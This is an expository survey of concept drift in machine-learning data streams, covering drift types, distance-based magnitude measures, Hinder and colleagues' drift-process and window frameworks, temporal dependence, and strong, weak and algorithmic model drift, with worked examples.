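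In incremental drift, the concept itself moves. Suppose a thermometer's readings are spread evenly between 20 and 21 degrees before a drift and between 22 and 23 degrees after it. If the sensor wears out slowly, the whole range slides upwards, and halfway through the drift the readings lie between 21 and 22 degrees, a range with no readings under either the old or the new concept. If a second sensor instead takes over more and more of the measurements, half the readings at the midpoint lie between 20 and 21 degrees and half between 22 and 23. The magnitude of the drift in total variation is 1 in both cases, but the path length is 2 for the worn sensor and 1 for the replacement. The worn sensor is therefore a counterexample to Webb and colleagues' remark that path length equals magnitude when drift is monotone.

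For a yes/no variable, an intermediate state can't be distinguished from a mixture of the starting and ending distributions. If the probability of "yes" moves from 0.2 to 0.5, for example, 0.35 is both a point along the way and an equal mixture of the two.

Probabilistic drift is always incremental under total variation, although Webb and colleagues say it need not be. The mixture formula gives D(e,t) = f_t D(e,s) and D(t,s) = (1 − f_t)D(e,s), so as f_t rises, the distance from the old concept can only grow and the distance to the new one can only shrink. The same is true of Hellinger distance, because its square is convex. Their claim makes more sense for their example, in which engineers test a new sensor node by switching it and the old one on and off. If the concept at each moment is that of the active node, it jumps back and forth, and five switches between fully different concepts give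 a path length of 5. The path length is 1 if the concept is instead the mixture expected by an observer who doesn't know which node is active.

The definitions of gradual and incremental drift remain unsettled. Bayram and colleagues list "stepwise drift" and "development drift" as other names for incremental drift and note that some authors treat it as a kind of gradual drift. *When to Retrain* (2026), a study of retraining policies, defines gradual drift as a continuous interpolation from the old concept to the new. Interpolating the probabilities produces a mixture of the two concepts, while interpolating a model's parameters produces incremental drift.

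*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives each form a formula. Abrupt drift is a step from one distribution to another at time t₀, and incremental drift moves a parameter at constant speed. In gradual drift, the new concept's share is

s(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−4(t − t₀)/w)),

where w is the nominal duration. Over a period of length w centred on t₀, this share rises only from 12% to 88%. Some mixing occurs before and after, so the curve has no exact beginning or end, and no concept on it is stable in Webb and colleagues' strict sense.

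The form of a drift affects how quickly old data lose their influence. Consider a learner that keeps a running summary and multiplies the weight of every past observation by α < 1 at each step. After an abrupt drift, the old concept's share of the summary halves every ln 2/ln(1/α) steps, or 69 steps for α = 0.99. A learner that keeps only the last W observations has dropped all data from the old concept after W steps. Under incremental drift at a steady speed, the weighted summary stays behind the current concept by a constant amount.

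### Concepts that return

Webb and colleagues illustrate recurring drift with a phone app that its owner uses one way at home and another way at work. Each concept returns when the owner goes back to that place, at no regular interval. In cyclical drift, concepts return in a fixed order, as the seasons do, with incremental drift between them.

A cycle can be regular in several ways. A shop that holds one-day sales has a concept of fixed duration, even if the time between sales varies. A shop that closes at the same hour every day has drift that starts at a fixed time, but how long the last customers take to leave varies. Such regularities can make drift predictable, unlike the timing of a market crash. The formal condition requires an exact return, with a distance of 0, so Webb and colleagues assume an unchanging climate when they use the weather as an example.

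*Learning from Data Streams* (2022) defines concept drift as an unforeseeable change, so it counts hotter summers and cooler winters as part of the concept. Under the standard definition, these seasonal changes are drift because the distributions in July and January differ. Giving the model the month as an input may keep P(Y|X) constant, but P(X) still changes. A learner can use the forecast of a predictable change whether or not the change is called drift.

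Recognising a returning concept requires an additional mechanism. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* points out that a fading summary treats a returning concept like a new one, because it weights observations by their age, not by which concept produced them.

### Blips and the requirement to persist

A blip is a concept that replaces the dominant one for a very short time. Webb and colleagues give the example of Cyber Monday, when online shops offer large discounts for a day. A learner that adapts to the sale may lose accuracy afterwards unless it restores its old model. A blip differs from an outlier, which is a single observation that is unusual under the current concept.

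The condition printed for blip drift is s − e ≤ β, where e is when the supposed blip ends and s is when the next concept starts. This is the condition for abrupt drift with a different name for the threshold. It limits the gap between the two concepts, not the length of the blip, so a pricing rule that had been in force for ten years would count as a blip if another rule replaced it overnight. The paper's list of symbols describes β as the maximum duration of drift "to and from a concept", which suggests a different condition. If the preceding concept ended at time r, the intended condition is probably s − r ≤ β, since that period contains the blip and the transitions on both sides of it. The user must also set φ below the length of the blip, or the blip will not count as a stable concept.

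Other authors exclude the shortest changes from the definition of drift. According to Bayram and colleagues, *A Segment-Based Drift Adaptation Method for Data Streams* (2022) adds the requirement that successive drifts lie more than one time step apart, so that a new concept lasts for at least two time points. Song (2020) explains in *Concept Drift Adaptation for Real-time Prediction* that this is needed because every adaptation method lags by at least one observation. If each new concept vanished after one step, a learner would always be adapting to a concept that had already gone.

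The requirement excludes a distribution that changes for only one step and a stream that switches concept at every step. Bayram and colleagues say that it separates drift from outliers and noise, but the requirement isn't needed to exclude many outliers, since an unchanged distribution can produce rare values. Incremental drift would fail the requirement if every small change counted as a separate drift. Song avoids this by treating the whole transition as one drift and requiring a stable period after it. The definition still excludes a stream that never stops changing.

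If a change must last more than one time step to count as drift, the unit of time affects what counts. A one-day sale lasts one step in daily data, so it isn't drift, but it lasts 24 steps in hourly data, so it is. Nobody can tell whether a change is drift when it first appears, because that depends on the next step.

### Which categories depend on the user

The process that generates the data determines whether two concepts are identical, whether one concept is a mixture of two others, and whether an earlier concept has returned. Whether drift is abrupt, major or a blip also depends on a threshold. A change that takes three hours is abrupt if the threshold δ is a day and extended if δ is an hour. Incremental drift has no threshold of its own, but a drift may move steadily away from the old concept under one distance measure and not under another.

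Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds make the categories subjective, and they recommend reporting the measures instead. Magnitude and path length still depend on the chosen distance function, but they are defined between any two times, even in a stream that never stabilizes. The categories in the table require stable periods, and Webb and colleagues question whether many real streams have them.

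### How learners respond to drift of a given size

To find out how much the magnitude of an abrupt drift matters, Webb and colleagues generated 100 artificial streams of 300,000 observations each, with an abrupt drift after step 100,000. Five inputs with three possible values each gave 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Each combination always had the same label, one of three possible, so a perfect model would make no errors. The researchers tracked the errors of 13 learning methods, averaged over blocks of 1,000 steps.

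In one set of streams, the drift was purely real and its magnitude was the share of the 243 combinations that received a new label. This magnitude is the same as the drift's scope, so it counts inputs and not observations. For every method, a larger drift caused a larger immediate jump in error. Recovery followed three patterns:

- Naive Bayes, which treats the inputs as independent within each class, took longer to recover from larger drifts. So did OzaBoost, which combines the votes of several models.
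- Four methods, among them the Hoeffding tree, took equally long to recover whatever the magnitude. A Hoeffding tree is a decision tree that grows a new branch once the stream provides enough evidence that the branch will help.
- For the remaining seven, recovery time did not follow magnitude. A learner with a detector called EDDM, which monitors the distance between errors, recovered much faster when all the labels had changed than when half or three quarters had.

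Webb and colleagues did not investigate the reasons. The last result may occur because a complete change triggers the detector quickly and leads to a new model, while a partial change leaves an outdated model in use for longer.

In the other set of streams, error jumped, and more so for larger drifts, even though the drift was purely virtual and one might expect it to have little effect on decision trees. Naive Bayes did not return to the error it would have had without drift, even with a drift detector. For eight methods, including the Hoeffding tree, larger drifts led to better recovery and a lower final error. Webb and colleagues call the distance used here Hellinger distance, but their printed formula leaves out the square roots. If they computed it as printed, the magnitudes are not comparable with other Hellinger distances.

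Their explanation for the lower error is that some combinations too rare for the trees to learn before the drift became common afterwards, and the trees then learned to distinguish them. To check how long the benefit lasted, they ran the Hoeffding tree for 1.1 million steps on 1,000 pairs of streams, each with one stable stream and one with a drift of magnitude 0.7. At the end, the tree had the lower error on the drifting stream in 126 pairs and on the stable stream in 75, and the rest were ties (sign test, p = 0.0001).

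The experiment shows that two drifts can both be "abrupt and virtual" and still have very different effects, depending on their size. It does not establish how much a drift of a given magnitude matters in other settings, because the task favoured decision trees, as Webb and colleagues note, and they tested only one kind of concept before and after the drift.

### Measuring drift in real streams

Researchers can compute D(t,u) directly in a simulation, where the distributions are known, but not from real data, which rarely include more than one observation from any given moment. *Understanding Concept Drift* (Webb, Lee and colleagues, 2017) instead estimates one distribution from all observations in one period, another from those in a second period, and the total variation distance between the two. To estimate the distributions, the paper divides each numeric input into five bins that hold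 equal numbers of observations and counts how often each combination of bins occurs.

For drift in P(Y|X), they compute a distance for each combination of inputs x and take a weighted average:

Σ_x ½[P_t(x) + P_u(x)] × ½ Σ_y |P_t(y|x) − P_u(y|x)|.

Here t and u are the two periods. Each x is weighted by its average probability across them, so a change for common inputs counts more than the same change for rare inputs. A matching formula gives the drift in P(X|Y).

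Their first example uses electricity prices and demand in two Australian states, recorded every half hour from May 1996 to December 1998. For each day, they compared the previous 30 days with the next 30. The estimated drift in the inputs rose suddenly on 2 May 1997, when a trial market between the states began. Until then, Victoria's price and demand and the transfer between the states had been constant in the data. Separate estimates for each input showed that these three accounted for most of the increase, which a single estimate for all inputs would not have shown.

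Part of the rise in the overall estimate may be sampling error, although the change in the Victorian price is clear from the data. Each 30-day period contains 1,440 observations. The five inputs could fall into at most 25 combinations of bins while three of them were constant, but up to 3,125 afterwards. Two samples spread so thinly will differ even if they come from the same distribution. For example, the shares of heads in two samples of 100 tosses of a fair coin differ by about 0.06 on average.

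Webb and colleagues acknowledge that such errors accumulate as inputs are added. They also prove that adding a variable never reduces the true distance. With many inputs, the magnitude tends towards 1 and no longer separates large drifts from small ones. Later methods, described on Webb's research page *Concept Drift*, compute exact distances between simplified models of high-dimensional distributions, so the results are only as accurate as those models.

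Satellite images of French farmland gave the following magnitudes between 5 May and 29 November 2013:

| Distribution | Estimated magnitude |
|---|---|
| Inputs, P(X) | 0.68 |
| Inputs within each type of land use, P(X\|Y) | 0.76 |
| Land use, P(Y) | 0.00 |
| Land use given the inputs, P(Y\|X) | 0.48 |

P(Y) stayed the same because each place had one land-use label for the whole year. Webb and colleagues infer that P(Y|X) had to change because P(X) did, but this doesn't follow in general. If two products have the same defect rate, a factory can make more of one and less of the other without changing either the overall defect rate or the rate for each product. A more direct reason to expect real drift in the satellite data is that the same colour indicates different crops at different times of year. Wheat fields, for example, are green in May and harvested by November.

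The amount of drift measured also depends on the length of the periods compared. In a month of airline data, the mix of flights changed a great deal from Friday to Saturday and from Saturday to Sunday, but little between successive weekdays. There was almost no drift between the first two whole weeks, because both contained the same weekly cycle. Drift between later weeks was much larger and came mainly from the airports and the lengths of flights, whereas the time of day contributed most to daily drift.

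## Can drift be defined independently of the sample?

Hinder and colleagues object in their 2023 survey that the standard definition of drift depends on the sample and not on the process behind it. Suppose a camera at a crossroads records whether passing vehicles are lorries, which make up 20% of vehicles from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. and 40% from 6 p.m. to 6 a.m. If the camera records one vehicle every hour, some observations come from different distributions, so the stream has drift under the standard definition. If it records one vehicle a day, at noon, every observation comes from the same distribution, so there is no drift, even though the traffic is the same.

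Data are also not enough to determine the concept at a single moment. One observation is too few, and in continuous time the probability that a second occurs at exactly the same instant is zero.

In *The Window Dilemma* (2026), Gower-Winter and Krempl nevertheless keep the point-by-point definition and mention only in passing that some researchers prefer to model a process.

### Drift processes

Hinder, Artelt and Hammer (2019), in *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains*, proposed such a model, in which the time of an observation is itself random. A drift process consists of a distribution π over observation times and a data distribution P_t for each time t. To generate an observation, draw a time T from π, and then draw the data X from the distribution for that time. Repeating these steps gives independent pairs (X,T) from a single joint distribution:

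P(X ∈ A, T ∈ W) = ∫_W P_t(A) dπ(t).

Here A is any set of possible data and W any set of times. With finitely many times, the integral is a sum. If the camera is as likely to record a vehicle by day as by night, the joint distribution is:

| | Day | Night | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Other vehicle | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A time window is a set of times W with π(W) > 0, and its distribution is the average of the concepts in force during it:

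P_W(A) = (1/π(W)) ∫_W P_t(A) dπ(t).

A window W can consist of separate intervals, such as all nights in March. Its distribution P_W may differ from the distribution P_t at every moment in the window. For example, the share of lorries between 3 p.m. and 9 p.m. averages 30%, although it is always either 20% or 40%. Unlike P_t, P_W can be estimated from data, because the observations in W form an independent sample from P_W that grows as the stream is sampled more densely.

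A drift process has drift if two times s and t, drawn independently from π, satisfy P_s ≠ P_t with probability greater than zero. For the camera this probability is 1/2, because the two times are equally likely to fall in the same half of the day or in different halves. In a sample of ten vehicles, there is a 1 in 512 chance that all ten come from the same half of the day. That sample would have no drift under the point-by-point definition, but the process has drift whichever vehicles the camera records. Using more than two times would not change which processes have drift. A finite sample contains finitely many pairs of times, so if the distributions differ with probability zero for each pair, the probability that they differ for any pair in the sample is also zero.

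The definition still depends on when observations can occur, although the model represents this schedule explicitly as π. A camera that records only at noon has a different π, with all its probability on noon, so its drift process has no drift.

### Changes that nobody could observe

Suppose the share of lorries is 40% at exactly midnight and 20% at every other instant. Under the standard definition, applied to continuous time, the stream has drift because the concept differs between two times. Under the definition with random times, it has no drift because the probability of an observation at exactly midnight is zero. Hinder and colleagues regard such a change as a mathematical artefact, since no amount of data could show it.

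Under this definition, a change of any duration counts as drift, provided that observations can fall within it. Some other definitions require a new concept to persist. If the share of lorries differs for one minute each day and observation times are spread evenly, two random times have different concepts with probability 2 × (1/1,440) × (1,439/1,440), or about 0.0014, which is enough for drift.

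In the 2024 journal version of their survey, Hinder and colleagues state that the two definitions agree whenever the set of possible times is finite or countable. Their claim also requires every time to have positive probability. Without that condition, the noon camera is a counterexample if the possible times are the 24 hours of the day, because the concepts at noon and midnight differ but the camera never records at midnight.

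### Why drift is dependence on time

For data that consist of numbers or lists of numbers, each of these conditions is equivalent to drift:

- For every fixed distribution, there is a positive probability that the concept at a random time differs from it.
- There is a positive probability that the concept at a random time differs from the average over the whole period.
- Some two windows have different distributions.
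- The data X and the time T are statistically dependent.

The table illustrates the last condition. If the type of vehicle were independent of the time, the probability of a lorry at night would be the product of the totals, 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15. The actual probability is 0.20. If the share of lorries were the same by day and by night, say p, both probabilities would be p × 0.50.

The general argument has the same structure. By the definition of a window's distribution,

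P(X ∈ A, T ∈ W) = P_W(A) π(W).

Let P̄ be the distribution of the data over the whole period, and let π be the distribution of observation times. Data and time are independent if the probability that an observation lies in a set A and its time lies in a window W equals P̄(A) π(W) for every A and W. This holds exactly when the data in every window have the distribution P̄.

For numerical data, if every window has the distribution P̄, then P_t equals P̄ at each time t, except for a set of times with probability zero. If the times at which P_t(A) is greater than P̄(A) had positive probability, they would form a window over which the average of P_t(A) was greater than P̄(A), which contradicts the assumption. The same argument applies to times at which P_t(A) is smaller. A countable collection of sets A is enough to determine a distribution of numerical data, so the exceptions for all of them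 together still have probability zero. Some more exotic data spaces have no such collection. For these, Hinder, Artelt and Hammer define a stricter notion, "proper drift", and prove that it is equivalent to dependence.

They also prove that if a stream drifts in continuous time, the data before some moment t₀ have a different distribution from the data after it. Suppose there were no such moment. The data up to any time would then have the distribution P̄. The data between any two times would too, because the distribution over a longer period is a weighted average of the distributions over the shorter periods that make it up, so there would be no drift.

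Hinder, Artelt and Hammer see this result as justifying methods that search for change points. It guarantees that some split of the stream reveals the drift, but the concept need not change at the split. If the camera runs for 24 hours from 6 a.m., the share is 20% before noon and 33% after, although the traffic doesn't change at noon. Some pairs of windows also show no difference, since any two whole days have the same 30% share.

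The 2019 paper calls a difference between windows "model drift" because a sufficiently flexible model trained on a window would learn that window's distribution. The definition does not depend on any particular model. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to specific classes of models and losses, which the next section covers.

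### Uses of the dependence form

The equivalence turns a question about infinitely many distributions into one about two random variables, for which statistical tests exist. Hinder, Artelt and Hammer used it to build a drift detector in *Towards Non-Parametric Drift Detection via Dynamic Adapting Window Independence Drift Detection (DAWIDD)* (2020).

Dependence works in both directions, so the time can also be studied as a function of the data. *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions* defines the drifting part of the data space as

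{x : P(T | X = x) ≠ P(T)}.

In the camera's data, the probability that a lorry was recorded at night is 0.20/0.30, or 67%. For any other vehicle, it is 0.30/0.70, or 43%. Neither figure is 50%, so both types of vehicle belong to the drifting part. If the camera also recognised buses, and they made up 5% of traffic at all hours, a bus would be equally likely to have been recorded by day or by night, so buses would lie outside the drifting part.

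The variable T can be something other than time. *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (2025) also applies the term "drift" to data from different locations or equipment. If T is the laboratory that produced a blood test, drift means that results depend on the laboratory. The same definition therefore covers dataset shift between laboratories. The conditions about moments and intervals no longer apply, because laboratories have no natural order.

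For labelled data, the three kinds of change correspond to three kinds of dependence:

| Kind of change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Any drift | (X,Y) and T are dependent |
| Virtual drift | X and T are dependent |
| Real drift | Y and T are dependent given X |

The preprint of Hinder and colleagues' survey has "independence" in the sentence on real drift, a misprint that the journal version corrects.

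Real drift requires relevance Y and period T to be dependent given the topic X, as they are in the example of the house purchase. Suppose that half of the articles on dwelling houses arrive before the purchase and half after it, and that half of them are relevant overall. If Y and T were independent given X, the probability that such an article is both relevant and from the later period would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The actual probability is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. In the housing crisis, by contrast, an article on dwelling houses is relevant with probability 0.9 both before and after, so Y and T are independent given X. The period still helps to predict relevance for someone who doesn't know the topic, because relevant articles become more common overall.

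The condition also covers inputs that occur in only one period. If snowy images appear only after a certain date, a snowy image already identifies its period, so the date adds no information, and there are no earlier snowy images to compare it with. There is no real drift as long as the labelling stays constant within each period and, for images that occur in both periods, between them.

### Starting from windows

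Most algorithms for data streams learn from a window of recent observations and never estimate the distribution at a single time. *An Algorithm-Centered Approach To Model Streaming Data* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2024) therefore starts from windows. Its "windowed distribution system" contains a collection of windows, a collection of null windows and a distribution for each window. A null window is a set of times too small to provide any data. The definition uses neither π nor P_t.

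Four axioms govern the windows:

- Several windows that don't overlap form a window when combined.
- No window is a null window, and any overlap of two windows is either a window or a null window. What remains of a window after removing another can be divided into finitely many pieces of these two kinds.
- The windows are fine enough to describe every set of times of interest within them.
- A set of times whose overlap with every window is null is itself null.

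The first axiom reflects the fact that combining two large enough samples gives another large enough sample. Three more axioms relate the distributions of different windows. Windows that differ only by a null window have the same distribution. If a sequence of growing windows fills a larger window, their distributions approach that of the larger one. The distribution of several combined windows is a weighted average of their separate distributions, and the weights stay in the same proportions whichever of the windows are combined.

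Drift in this framework means that not all windows have the same distribution. Every drift process produces a windowed distribution system, through the averages P_W. To go the other way, one has to recover π from the windows, and drift makes this possible. Suppose that the share of lorries is 20% by day, 40% by night and 35% overall. If the weight of the night is w, then

0.2(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.35,

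so w = 0.75, and three quarters of the observations must come from the night. If the share were 20% by day and by night, the overall share would be 20% for every w, and the windows would contain no information about the observation times. Hinder and colleagues point out that a system without drift may not even have a compatible π.

The two frameworks are interchangeable if there is drift, the time horizon is finite and the data and times belong to ordinary spaces such as the real numbers. A finite horizon means that one window contains the whole stream apart from a null set. The restriction matters because no probability distribution can give every day of an endless stream the same weight, since the weights would sum to zero or infinity instead of one. A drift process over an endless stream must give later days less and less weight, whereas a system of windows only needs weights that are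 consistent with one another. Hinder and colleagues conjecture that their framework can handle infinite horizons but leave this to future work.

To test the reconstruction, they computed window distributions from randomly generated drift processes and gave only these distributions to an algorithm. The algorithm alternated between estimating the concepts and estimating the observation times. Across 500 runs for each setting, it recovered the concepts almost exactly and the observation times less precisely. The algorithm received exact distributions rather than samples, so the experiment confirms the theory but doesn't show how much data a real application would need.

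A second experiment used simulated water consumption. A traditional water meter shows the total used over a window, the time since the last reading, but a water network's operator needs to know the demand at each hour. Hinder and colleagues simulated 12,000 households over 28 days, with four readings a day on average, and fitted a model to 3,500 of them. They report very precise estimates of peak demand. The model relied on the readings and on the assumption that households draw random amounts of water at random times.

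### When observations depend on one another

The pairs (X,T) in a drift process are independent. Observations in many streams are dependent; for example, the temperature at 3:01 is usually close to the temperature at 3:00. *Learning from Data Streams* defines temporal dependence as P(X_t | X_u) ≠ P(X_t) for some times t and u, and notes that it can occur with a fixed concept, when an unchanging rule generates each value from the one before. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) also treats temporal dependence and distribution shift as separate problems.

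*Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation* (2018), on the other hand, argues that any stream with drift also has temporal dependence. Whether this is true depends on what the observer knows. Suppose two vehicles pass in quick succession and an observer doesn't know the time of day. If the first is a lorry, night becomes more likely, and the probability that the second is also a lorry rises from 0.30 to (½ × 0.2² + ½ × 0.4²)/0.30 = 0.33. An observer with a clock learns nothing from the first vehicle about the second. The drift process corresponds to the observer with a clock, because its definition treats the time as known.

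Real dependence, which remains when the time is known, needs a different model. In *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) distinguish a drift process, which has a distribution at each time, from a stochastic process, which has one value at each time in any given run. They compare a drift process to a stream of ballots, where the distribution matters more than any single vote, and a stochastic process to the temperature of an object.

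With many independent runs of the same stochastic process, such as the temperature records of a thousand identical machines, the problem reduces to the earlier one. Taking one reading from each machine at a random time gives an independent sample from a drift process. This process has no drift exactly when the series is stationary outside a set of times with probability zero, where "stationary" means that the value has the same distribution at every time. The printed theorem states this condition the wrong way round, but the proof is correct.

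In its usual, stricter sense, which the 2019 paper adopts, the term means that the joint distribution of any group of values stays the same when all their times shift by the same amount. For example, a fair coin's tosses might be independent until noon and afterwards always repeat the previous result. The probability of heads is 1/2 throughout, so single tosses show no drift, but pairs of successive tosses do. Hinder, Artelt and Hammer include such changes by treating groups of values as the data.

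### A single run

A monitoring system usually observes only one run of a process. To estimate the distribution of a machine's temperature at noon, it could take a thousand readings between 12:00 and 12:01. Independent readings would show the distribution, but successive temperatures are nearly identical, so the readings mostly show this machine's temperature on that day. A longer window would contain more varied readings, but the distribution may change during it. Hinder and colleagues call this dilemma the "uncertainty principle of drift learning".

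Averages over time approach averages over all possible runs under conditions known as ergodicity and mixing. These conditions usually require an infinite time horizon, so Hinder and colleagues doubt that they are relevant in practice.

Dependence can also make a statistical test unreliable. Suppose a record of 100 coin tosses contains only ten separate tosses, each written down ten times in a row. The difference between the shares of heads in the first and second halves has a standard deviation of 0.32, against 0.10 for 100 separate tosses, so a test that assumes independence will often report a change where there is none. *A Kernel Independence Test for Random Processes* shows that earlier procedures for judging the significance of a common measure of dependence work for independent pairs but fail for random processes, and it proposes a replacement.

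Even if the distribution over all possible runs were known, it might not be what a monitoring system needs. Hinder and colleagues give three examples:

- A series starts at 1 or −1 and switches sign once, at a random time. If both starting values are equally likely, the series is stationary, because half of all runs are at 1 at any moment. Yet every single run contains an obvious jump.
- A random linear rule assigns labels to inputs, and an independent rule replaces it every N steps. Averaged over all possible rules, every input has either label with equal probability at all times, so this series is stationary too. A model that has learned one rule nevertheless becomes useless when the next one arrives.
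- A series follows a sine wave with a random starting point. It is stationary if the starting point is uniform over the whole cycle, but not if part of the cycle is excluded. In both cases, two observations at random times are enough to determine the starting point and predict the rest of the wave.

The second example is stationary only in the weaker sense. Two successive observations share a rule unless a replacement falls between them, and replacements come at fixed steps, so the joint distribution of successive observations varies over time. Choosing the first replacement time at random would make the example stationary in the stronger sense too. The first example is already stationary in both senses, so it alone shows that a stationary process can produce runs that everyone would describe as changing.

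Applying stationarity to each run separately doesn't help, because any temperature that changes over time would then count as drift. Hinder and colleagues prove that if the values at two random times are always equal, the run is constant except on a set of times with probability zero.

They propose "consistency" instead. The user first chooses a set F of functions, each of which assigns a loss to every value and time. One can then choose a single function for the whole run, or divide the run into windows and choose a function for each. The run is consistent if dividing it never reduces the total loss:

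inf Σ_i ∫_{W_i} f_i(x_t,t) dπ(t) = inf ∫ f(x_t,t) dπ(t) < ∞.

The infimum on the left covers all finite divisions into windows W_i and all choices of f_i from F, while the one on the right covers all single functions f from F. If F measures the distance from sine curves with any starting point, a sine wave is consistent because one curve fits it perfectly. A wave that jumps forward in the middle is inconsistent because two curves fit it better than one. If F measures only the distance from constant values, even the undisturbed wave is inconsistent. Consistency therefore depends on both the run and the class of models, and Hinder and colleagues note that it is similar to the model-based definitions of drift.

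Their experiments support the distinction between runs and distributions. A change-point detector located the jump in the first example to within two observations, whether or not the series was stationary. When given one observation from each of many runs, it raised an alarm only for the non-stationary series. Two standard stationarity tests, applied to single runs, gave p-values that did not differ between stationary and non-stationary versions.

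In a further comparison with 1,000 runs per setting, a method that fitted a global curve and checked the remainder for structure could detect a wave that jumped forward in time, while none of the existing methods could. That method had an advantage because the researchers let it fit sums of sines and cosines to periodic signals.

Hinder and colleagues left open how much the difference between stationarity and drift matters in practice, and how to define a "dependent drift process" combining dependence with a distribution for each time. Later work has continued to use the original model. For example, *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) uses it to study cyberattacks in network traffic.

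## When does a change in the data make a model out of date?

Drift depends only on the data, but whether a model is out of date also depends on which other models the learner could have chosen and on the loss function used to score errors.

### Three meanings of "model drift"

"Model drift" can mean that a fixed model performs worse than before, as the news filter does once the reader becomes choosier. The next section discusses whether worse performance is a good reason to retrain.

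The term can also mean that a different model is now the best one, as happens after the purchase of the house. The 2019 definition by Hinder and colleagues counts any difference between two windows, which is the special case of a model that has to reproduce the whole distribution. A model that also predicts the mix of topics would be out of date after the housing crisis, but the filter would not.

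Finally, the deployed system itself may change. *When to Retrain* distinguishes a model that is frozen between retrains from one that receives a small update after every labelled observation. Even if the distribution is fixed, the second kind may label the same article differently from one day to the next because the latest examples happened to be unusual.

A system that updates itself can still become outdated. *Black-Mamba* (Soriano, Tonellotto and Gotta, 2026) describes a forecasting system that updates a small part of itself only when its recent errors add up to more than a threshold. Soriano et al. set the threshold on earlier data and note that it may become too cautious or too sensitive if the noise or the speed of drift changes, which they call a slower form of aging.

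### Strong, weak and algorithmic drift

One way to limit the damage from drift is to bound it in advance. Theorists often use the inequality

L₂(h) ≤ L₁(h) + sup_{h′∈H} |L₂(h′) − L₁(h′)|,

where L₁(h) and L₂(h) are the risks of model h in windows W₁ and W₂, and H is the hypothesis class, the set of models that the learner can choose from. The last term is the largest change in risk for any model in the class. In the housing crisis, a rule that passes every article changes most, from a risk of 0.42 to 0.26. The bound for the news filter is therefore 0.10 + 0.16 = 0.26, although its risk stays at 0.10.

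Hinder and colleagues, in their 2022 paper on decision boundaries and loss, criticise such bounds for describing the worst case. They look instead at which models are best in each window. Let e₁(h) be the excess risk of h in W₁, the amount by which its risk exceeds the lowest that the class can reach or approach there:

e₁(h) = L₁(h) − inf_{h′∈H} L₁(h′),

and let e₂(h) be the same for W₂. They define three kinds of model drift:

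- **Strong:** no single model is near-best in both windows. There is a C > 0 such that every h in H has e₁(h) > C or e₂(h) > C.
- **Weak:** some near-best model stops being near-best. There is a C > 0 such that, for every positive ε < C, some h in H has e₁(h) ≤ ε and e₂(h) > C.
- **Algorithmic:** training on the new window beats training on the old one. For every δ > 0 there are a C > 0 and minimum sample sizes such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, L₂(A(S₁)) > L₂(A(S₂)) + C. Here A is the training algorithm, and S₁ and S₂ are samples from the two windows.

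A stream has one of these kinds of drift if some pair of windows meets the condition for that kind. Only the algorithmic kind involves a training procedure.

For the news filter, the class contains four rules based on the topic. Their excess risks before and after the purchase of the house, under 0–1 loss, are:

| Rule | Excess risk before | Excess risk after |
|---|---|---|
| Pass only dwelling houses | 0 | 0.80 |
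| Pass only holiday homes | 0.80 | 0 |
| Pass everything | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Pass nothing | 0.48 | 0.32 |

Every rule has an excess risk of at least 0.48 in one of the periods, so there is strong drift for any C below 0.48. In the housing crisis and when the reader becomes choosier, the old filter is still the only best rule, so there is neither strong nor weak drift.

### When several models are equally good

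Weak drift can occur without strong drift if two or more models tie for best on the old data. Hinder and colleagues show this with three inputs. In the first window, half the observations are x = 1 with label 0 and half are x = 2 with label 1. The second window adds x = 3 with label 1, and all three inputs are equally common. The model class contains two models. One predicts label 1 whenever x ≥ 2 (1[x≥2]), and the other only when x = 2 (1[x=2]).

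| Model | Risk in the first window | Risk in the second window |
|---|---|---|
| 1[x≥2] | 0 | 0 |
| 1[x=2] | 0 | 1/3 |

The paper misprints the second model as 1[x≠2], which would misclassify everything in the first window.

There is no strong drift, because 1[x≥2] is perfect in both windows. There is weak drift, because 1[x=2] was perfect and no longer is. Algorithmic drift depends on which model the learner chooses when both fit. If it always chooses 1[x=2], retraining reduces its risk by 1/3. If it always chooses 1[x≥2], retraining changes nothing. If it tosses a coin, retraining helps with probability 1/2, which is not enough for algorithmic drift, because the definition requires a probability as close to 1 as desired.

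The order of the windows matters for weak drift but not for strong drift. If x = 3 were present at first and then disappeared, the only near-best model at the start would be 1[x≥2]. It would remain perfect, so there would be no weak drift.

### How the three definitions are related

For a consistent learner, strong drift implies algorithmic drift, which implies weak drift. A learner is consistent if, with high probability, the risk of the model it returns approaches the lowest risk in the model class as the sample grows.

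Suppose there is strong drift with threshold C. Given enough data from W₁, a consistent learner returns a model whose excess risk in W₁ is at most C/2. By the definition of strong drift, this model's excess risk in W₂ is greater than C. Given enough data from W₂, the learner returns a new model whose excess risk in W₂ is at most C/2. The new model's risk in W₂ is therefore lower than the old model's by more than C/2, which is algorithmic drift.

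Suppose there is algorithmic drift. The model trained on W₁ is near-best in W₁, but in W₂ its risk exceeds the new model's by more than C. Its risk therefore also exceeds the lowest possible risk in W₂ by more than C. A model that was near-best in W₁ is no longer near-best in W₂, so there is weak drift.

The three-input example shows that neither implication holds in reverse. A learner that prefers 1[x=2] has algorithmic drift without strong drift, and one that prefers 1[x≥2] has weak drift without algorithmic drift.

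All three kinds of drift coincide if the loss is bounded and W₁ determines a unique best model. Unique means that any two sequences of models whose risks in W₁ approach the minimum have the same loss in the limit on every possible observation. If there is no strong drift, some sequence of models approaches the minimum risk in both windows. By uniqueness, every other sequence that approaches the minimum in W₁ has the same losses in the limit, so it also approaches the minimum in W₂, and there is no weak drift.

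"Every possible observation" includes inputs that never occur in W₁. In the example, the two models agree on inputs 1 and 2 but not on 3, so the best model isn't unique. Hinder and colleagues suggest regularization, such as limiting the size of a model's weights, because it reduces the number of models that fit equally well.

Under uniqueness, if one consistent learner gains from retraining, every other consistent learner with the same model class and loss gains too.

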